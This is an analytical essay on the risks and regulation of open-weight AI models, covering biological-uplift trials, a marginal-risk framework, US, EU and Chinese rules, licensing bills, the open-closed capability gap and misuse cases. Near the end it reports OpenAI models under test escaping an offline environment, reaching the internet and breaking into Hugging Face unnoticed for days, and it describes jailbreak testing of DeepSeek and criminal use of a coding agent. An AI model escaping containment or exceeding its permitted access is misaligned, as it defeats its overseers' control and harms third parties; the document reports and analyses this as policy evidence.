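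The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the unrestricted one nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained enough information to acquire the pathogen, though one came very close. All but one found the unrestricted version much more helpful. It supplied the information participants had missed when the organizers asked for it. But the organizers knew what to ask and could recognize a wrong answer, whereas participants wasted considerable time on facts and references the models had made up.

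These results show the effect of Llama 2's safeguards, but not how much the model added to a search engine, because no group worked with the web alone. Such a group might have come just as close to the goal, which would mean that the model had contributed nothing, or it might have made no progress. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection, saying they claimed only that a model makes the information easier to find and understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. That claim is plausible, but it is what a comparison with a web-only group would have tested.

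Their main conclusion was that open release of later models would do more harm than good, however well developers had safeguarded them, though the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that point. The hackathon cannot establish this conclusion, which depends on a forecast of what later models will be able to do.

Gopal and colleagues wanted to stop dangerous weights from spreading, but they recommended liability rather than licensing. A developer that released a model's weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would have to pay for any catastrophe above a set size that the model helped to cause, no matter who had misused it. They took the principle from nuclear power, where a plant's owner pays regardless of fault. Developers would also have to carry insurance, with higher premiums for models with more dangerous capabilities, and would face severe criminal penalties if they did not.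 A developer that could not find an insurer could not lawfully release its weights, so insurers would have a veto much like the one Altman had wanted to give an agency.

### Marginal risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for judging studies like this one. They argued that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing tools allow. The table applies the six steps to the hackathon.

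| Step | What an analyst should establish | What the hackathon offers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what harm, and with what resources | Someone with harmful intent, perhaps without training, plans to obtain a pathogen |
| Existing risk | What that person could do without open models | No measurement, since nobody worked with the web alone |
| Existing defenses | What already stands in the way | Safeguards on models, checks by DNA suppliers, and the need for laboratory skill |
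| Marginal risk | How much open weights add | More help than from a model with safeguards; no measured gain over the web |
| Ease of defense | Whether society could counter the added risk | A proposal for liability and insurance, but no test of new defenses |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the conclusion needs | Future models must be more capable, and a good plan must help in a real laboratory |

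Kapoor and colleagues judged that the hackathon covered the threat and the existing defenses at least in part, and marked the other four steps of their framework as absent. This seems harsh on the last step, because Gopal and colleagues said they were extrapolating. The criticism of the missing baseline is sound. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven misuse studies and found that only one completed all six steps. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself demonstrate an added risk.

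Neither side therefore had proof. Kapoor and colleagues had not shown that the risk of biological misuse was low, and several of them worked for organizations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. But they found a considerable marginal risk, and no easy defense, for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

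The framework also does not compare the added risk with the benefits of release, so it cannot show whether a model should be released. It cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The first studies with a web-only group

Two studies from early 2024 made the comparison that the hackathon had lacked. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 36 people plan biological attacks in teams. Some teams had only the web, and others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than the web-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND, the research institute that published the study, concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

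With so few teams, a couple of unusually able members could shift the outcome, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the method was sensitive to who was on each team. The models also still had their safeguards, and their refusals hindered participants. The result is therefore better evidence about the public versions of those two models than about open weights.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the web alone and the other half to use the web and GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

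Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for biologists and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not save either group any time. None of the gains was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 had no effect, because the trial had only 25 people in each arm. A trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, and is less likely to detect smaller ones. OpenAI acknowledged this and interpreted the figures as a sign that the model may have helped experts a little.

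The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. Although GPT-4 was closed, their result is the closest from early 2024 to a test of an open model without safeguards.

### Trials with the models of 2025 and 2026

The early null results no longer hold for written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. However, they did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that the novices were now limiting the combined performance.

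Experts also did better with a model's help. In the 2026 system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic described a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model earned 64% of the available score, while those with only the internet earned 37%, a statistically significant difference. But the graders did not consider any plan fully viable.

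The evidence from laboratory experiments is weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without language models. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. A 2025 trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but its ten participants were too few to support a firm conclusion.

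By late 2026, models clearly improved people's answers and plans, but nobody had shown that they enable a novice to carry out the work. Many novices could not handle the equipment or recognize a model's mistakes. Experienced biologists have neither problem, but as of mid-2026 no trial had measured how much a model helps them at the bench. The trial by Hong and colleagues also used models from mid-2025, which later ones have far surpassed.

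None of these trials compared an open-weight model with a closed one. They measured how much a capable model helps people beyond what they can find on the web, which is only part of the marginal risk of openness. That risk also depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones and on how well closed models' safeguards work. When an open model later matches a closed one, it makes all of that extra help newly available if the closed model reliably refuses harmful requests, but much less if people can easily get around the refusals.

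### Developers' tests of open-weight models

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and in computer attacks, then compared it with other models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It may have added slightly to what other open models already made possible in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

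This test fits the idea of marginal risk better than the hackathon did, because it considers what an attacker could do with the weights and compares that with the alternatives. Its weakness is that the baseline changes with each open release. If each developer only has to show that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than the last open one, a series of acceptable releases can add up to a large increase in risk. Tse and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

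Meta's model card for Llama 4 Maverick (2025) mentions testing whether the model would help people misuse biology, but gives no figures. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still failed to compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models. Kapoor and colleagues had made the same complaint almost three years earlier.

Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to assume the worst case, in which skilled people have modified the weights, and to treat a capability as dangerous sooner than they would in a closed model. They suggest postponing the release of any model that crosses a serious danger threshold. For less dangerous models, they recommend opening access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Outside security partners examined that model first, a wider group then gained access through a service, and the company published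 the weights only after its safety evaluations. Staging gives a developer time to find problems and act on them before it publishes the weights, but publication is still irreversible.

### Protection that stays in the weights

A safeguard for an open model has to withstand people who try to remove it, and most protections that developers add after training do not. The most promising alternative is to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist attempts to restore the missing abilities much better than models that developers tried to make safe after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

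Filtering dangerous material out of training data would give open-source advocates a protection they lacked in 2023, one that does not depend on controlling access. It would also weaken the prediction by Gopal and colleagues that open release spreads dangerous abilities no matter how well a developer has safeguarded the model. But a user can supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool, and a model that reasons well may be able to use it. Researchers also don't yet know exactly which training material produces which ability, so a developer cannot be sure of having removed enough. Filtering may also make a model less useful to legitimate users, since vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as a person planning an attack.

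## What happened to regulation and open models after 2023

Both sides in 2023 were mostly making predictions about markets and governments, which laboratory trials cannot settle. Later events provide some evidence, but no country has adopted the licensing scheme that Altman described, so nobody can compare frontier AI development with and without it. These events can still show how much of what each side feared happened even without licensing.

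### Governments mostly chose disclosure

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, within about a day of the Joint Statement. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results, but the department could not refuse a release. The department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

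Biden had also asked the department to study open-weight models. Its telecommunications agency replied in July 2024 that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act, but this advice placed no requirements on developers.

The closest thing to a federal license in those years was a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required companies to get permission before exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

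The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers that publish their model's weights under a free copyright license are exempt from the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, and report incidents. They do not need approval before release, but the Commission can later order a model off the market.

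California came closer to restricting releases. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and so not to the startups that opponents of licensing worried about. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar, and Illinois has since passed a law of its own. None of the three laws requires developers to get permission for their models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

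### Prior permission in China

China has combined a form of prior permission with a thriving open-weight industry. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, officials review the model before the service opens. Under a technical standard from early 2024, companies were to test the model with at least 2,000 questions and show that it refused at least 95 percent of those it should refuse, many of which are political.

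In the same period DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies published some of the world's strongest open weights, which shows that requiring prior permission does not necessarily end open release. Their releases are little evidence about the license proposed in 2023, because the Chinese rules cover public services and exempt research and products not offered to the public in China. A company can publish weights worldwide without promising to monitor or withdraw them, and that promise was the part of *Frontier AI Regulation* that open developers could not have kept. No one knows how many Chinese startups the filing process discouraged.

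### Altman's reversal and the approvals of 2026

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing about competition with China. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and barely mentioned AI safety. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be disastrous. Cruz was describing something broader than the license for the most capable models that Altman had proposed in 2023, but Altman did not repeat that proposal.

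A year later the US government began to act somewhat like a licensing agency, though there was no licensing law. According to *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the Trump administration had earlier set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. The article reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models in June to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It also reports that Anthropic had to halt its Mythos 5 model and could then restore it only to certain cyber-defense organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Huxiu called the result a de facto licensing system.

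In July, CNBC reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In August, the White House completed a voluntary testing framework but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered.

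This is a poor test of what the 2023 proponents wanted, since they had asked for public standards and a regulator with legal limits. It does bear on two of Howard's predictions. Howard expected approval rules to hurt open developers most, but the known cases all involved closed models. Howard also feared that only a favored few would have the strongest models, which was true for some months.

### Bills that would require a license

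By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Condition for release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval in advance | Independent verification organizations |
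| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations |

The MONITOR Act is therefore a licensing bill of the kind debated in 2023. Its approval requirement would presumably apply to posting weights as well as to launching a service. The SAFE AI Act would not create a general license, but a power to block releases could have much the same effect on a developer whose model worries the Secretary. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage.

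Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might restrict open weights without mentioning permission. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). If this requirement covers copies on other people's computers, no developer of open weights could meet it.

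AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) claimed that Congress had repeatedly seen bipartisan proposals to license only low-risk frontier models for open release, and that these proposals would criminalize uploading and even downloading open models. The first claim is partly right. In April 2024, four senators from both parties suggested tiered licenses that would allow open release of low-risk models, but this was a framework, not a bill. In December 2024, several of them introduced a bill to create a federal office that would review frontier models before deployment, but it lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. The criminal penalties fit a different proposal, which Hawley introduced alone in January 2025 to cut off trade in AI technology with China.

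The article also claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for "developer licensing and export controls". The licensing claim is true of OpenAI, at least in 2023. In a comment to the Commerce Department that June, the company supported registration and licensing for future, highly capable models. Anthropic, in its comment to the same inquiry, proposed that developers register large training runs in advance, which would inform the government without giving it a veto. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic called for export controls and federal testing. Anthropic's two documents support the claim about export controls but not the one about licensing.

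### Where the companies stand in late 2026

OpenAI has moved back toward regulation since Altman's 2025 testimony. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a gate would be a license if the government, rather than the developer, decided whether a model had passed. Huxiu described OpenAI as willing to cooperate with the summer's restrictions but opposed to making government approval permanent.

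In July 2026, officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta signed a public letter opposing one. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed later, but Anthropic did not, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, still opposed blanket bans, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. It had endorsed California's SB 53 the year before.

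Meta has become more cautious in practice than its signature suggests. In 2025 it delayed the largest Llama 4 model and indicated that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed, citing new safety concerns. AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI was publishing weights again, and described both companies as settling on the same policy of releasing weights only for models behind the frontier.

Hugging Face has changed its argument least. Begeek's *Pourquoi l’IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer* (2026) reports that Delangue was still warning in July 2026 against an industry controlled by four or five giants. Mozilla still advocates openness, but its questions have become more specific. Its *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) asks questions that the 2023 signatories had left open: what meaningful openness requires, where the guardrails should sit and who should have a say in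 setting them.

### A gap of about four months

Open models have stayed closer to the frontier than the proponents of licensing expected. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated that others usually take one or two years to reproduce a result. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to put the average gap between the best closed and open models at about four months. Perrigo gave a range of three to six months.

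Mozilla made a second estimate from data on how long a task a model can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It found a lag of 4.4 months, during a period when the task length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. The closed leader could therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. When the best closed model manages a 12-hour task half the time, the best open one manages about 7 hours. Open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and if both trends continued they would catch up in about 11 months. That seems too simple. Part of a follower's speed comes from imitating the leader, and there is less to imitate as the distance shrinks.

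Mozilla has an interest in finding a small gap, but Epoch's figure does not depend on Mozilla's calculation. More seriously, these comparisons understate how far open models are behind the leading laboratories, because they exclude some of the strongest models, which developers withhold or, as with Mythos, give only to chosen partners.

The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. An American licensing requirement would not have bound Chinese companies at home and might have given them even more of the open market, though they took the lead without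 it.

### Concentration without a license

In September 2026, the top four models on a widely used index of AI performance were closed, and the next four were open. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader, at 60 percent of the price. The leading models come from a handful of American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and this concentration developed with no licensing law in force.

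This supports the view of Widder and colleagues that the cost of chips and data concentrates the industry regardless of the rules on release. It does not show that Delangue was wrong about licensing, because a license could have made the concentration worse. There is no similar market with a license in which to measure that effect. The informal approvals of 2026 came too late to explain the concentration and have been too short-lived to show what a permanent system would do.

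Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that training would become cheap enough to escape control has fared well for models just behind the frontier. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The model uses 37 billion weights to process each word fragment, and it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and fragment, the run took

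6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. V3 competed with the leading American models of its day on many tests, and DeepSeek would not have needed a license for it even under American law. The looser "minimal requirements" that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for open models below the threshold might have applied.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

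Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop others from learning from it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that methods of distilling American models were becoming more sophisticated.

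Wider use of distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China, according to Reuters, but this does not show how much distillation has narrowed the gap. DeepSeek and its competitors have also published real improvements in training methods, so copying cannot be the only reason the gap is narrow.

Distillation weakens the case for a license that permits a closed service but forbids open weights, since a rival can use the service to build an open imitation. The two forms of release are still not equivalent, because a company that runs a service can look for suspicious accounts and block them, and an imitator gets only an incomplete copy of the behavior it sampled, not the model itself.

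### Misuse of open and closed models

Criminals and spies have used both open and closed models. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. It also reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used the same agent to attack about 30 targets, with the agent doing most of the work. In July 2025 Ukrainian investigators found malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, to generate commands for the computers it had infected. They linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

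The known cases of misuse involving Anthropic's models look worse than those involving open models, but Anthropic could see how its models were being used. Nobody monitors a model on a criminal's own computer, so a count of known incidents will make open models look safer than they are. The lack of a known catastrophe from open weights is weak evidence that they are safe, both because misuse can go unseen and because models capable of contributing to a catastrophe are so recent.

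Sexual images made without consent are the best-documented harm, and they allow a more informative comparison of open and closed models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month and judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal under laws on child abuse material. Offenders mostly used open image models on their own machines. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that users of Grok, xAI's closed chatbot, produced about three million sexualized images of real people in 11 days at the start of 2026. Closed access did not prevent this because xAI had allowed it. After the public objected, xAI restricted the feature within weeks, but no one can restrict image models that people have already downloaded.

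In July 2026, with no malicious user involved, OpenAI models under internal test broke out of an offline environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face. Perrigo reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. The episode weakens Altman's 2023 argument that keeping a model behind an API keeps the company in control of it. It also gives proponents of restriction an argument, since open models of similar ability could follow within months and anyone could then direct them. A deployment license would not have helped, because OpenAI had not deployed the models, but the development license proposed in 2023 was meant to cover such internal use.

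The recorded security benefits of openness come mostly from outsiders discovering flaws, so that users learn of the risks and developers can improve the next version. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing center ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers. Using a common technique for getting around safeguards, testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. That November the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code in 19 percent of ordinary cases, and in up to 27 percent when the request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike used the open weights so that filters on DeepSeek's own service would not affect the result.
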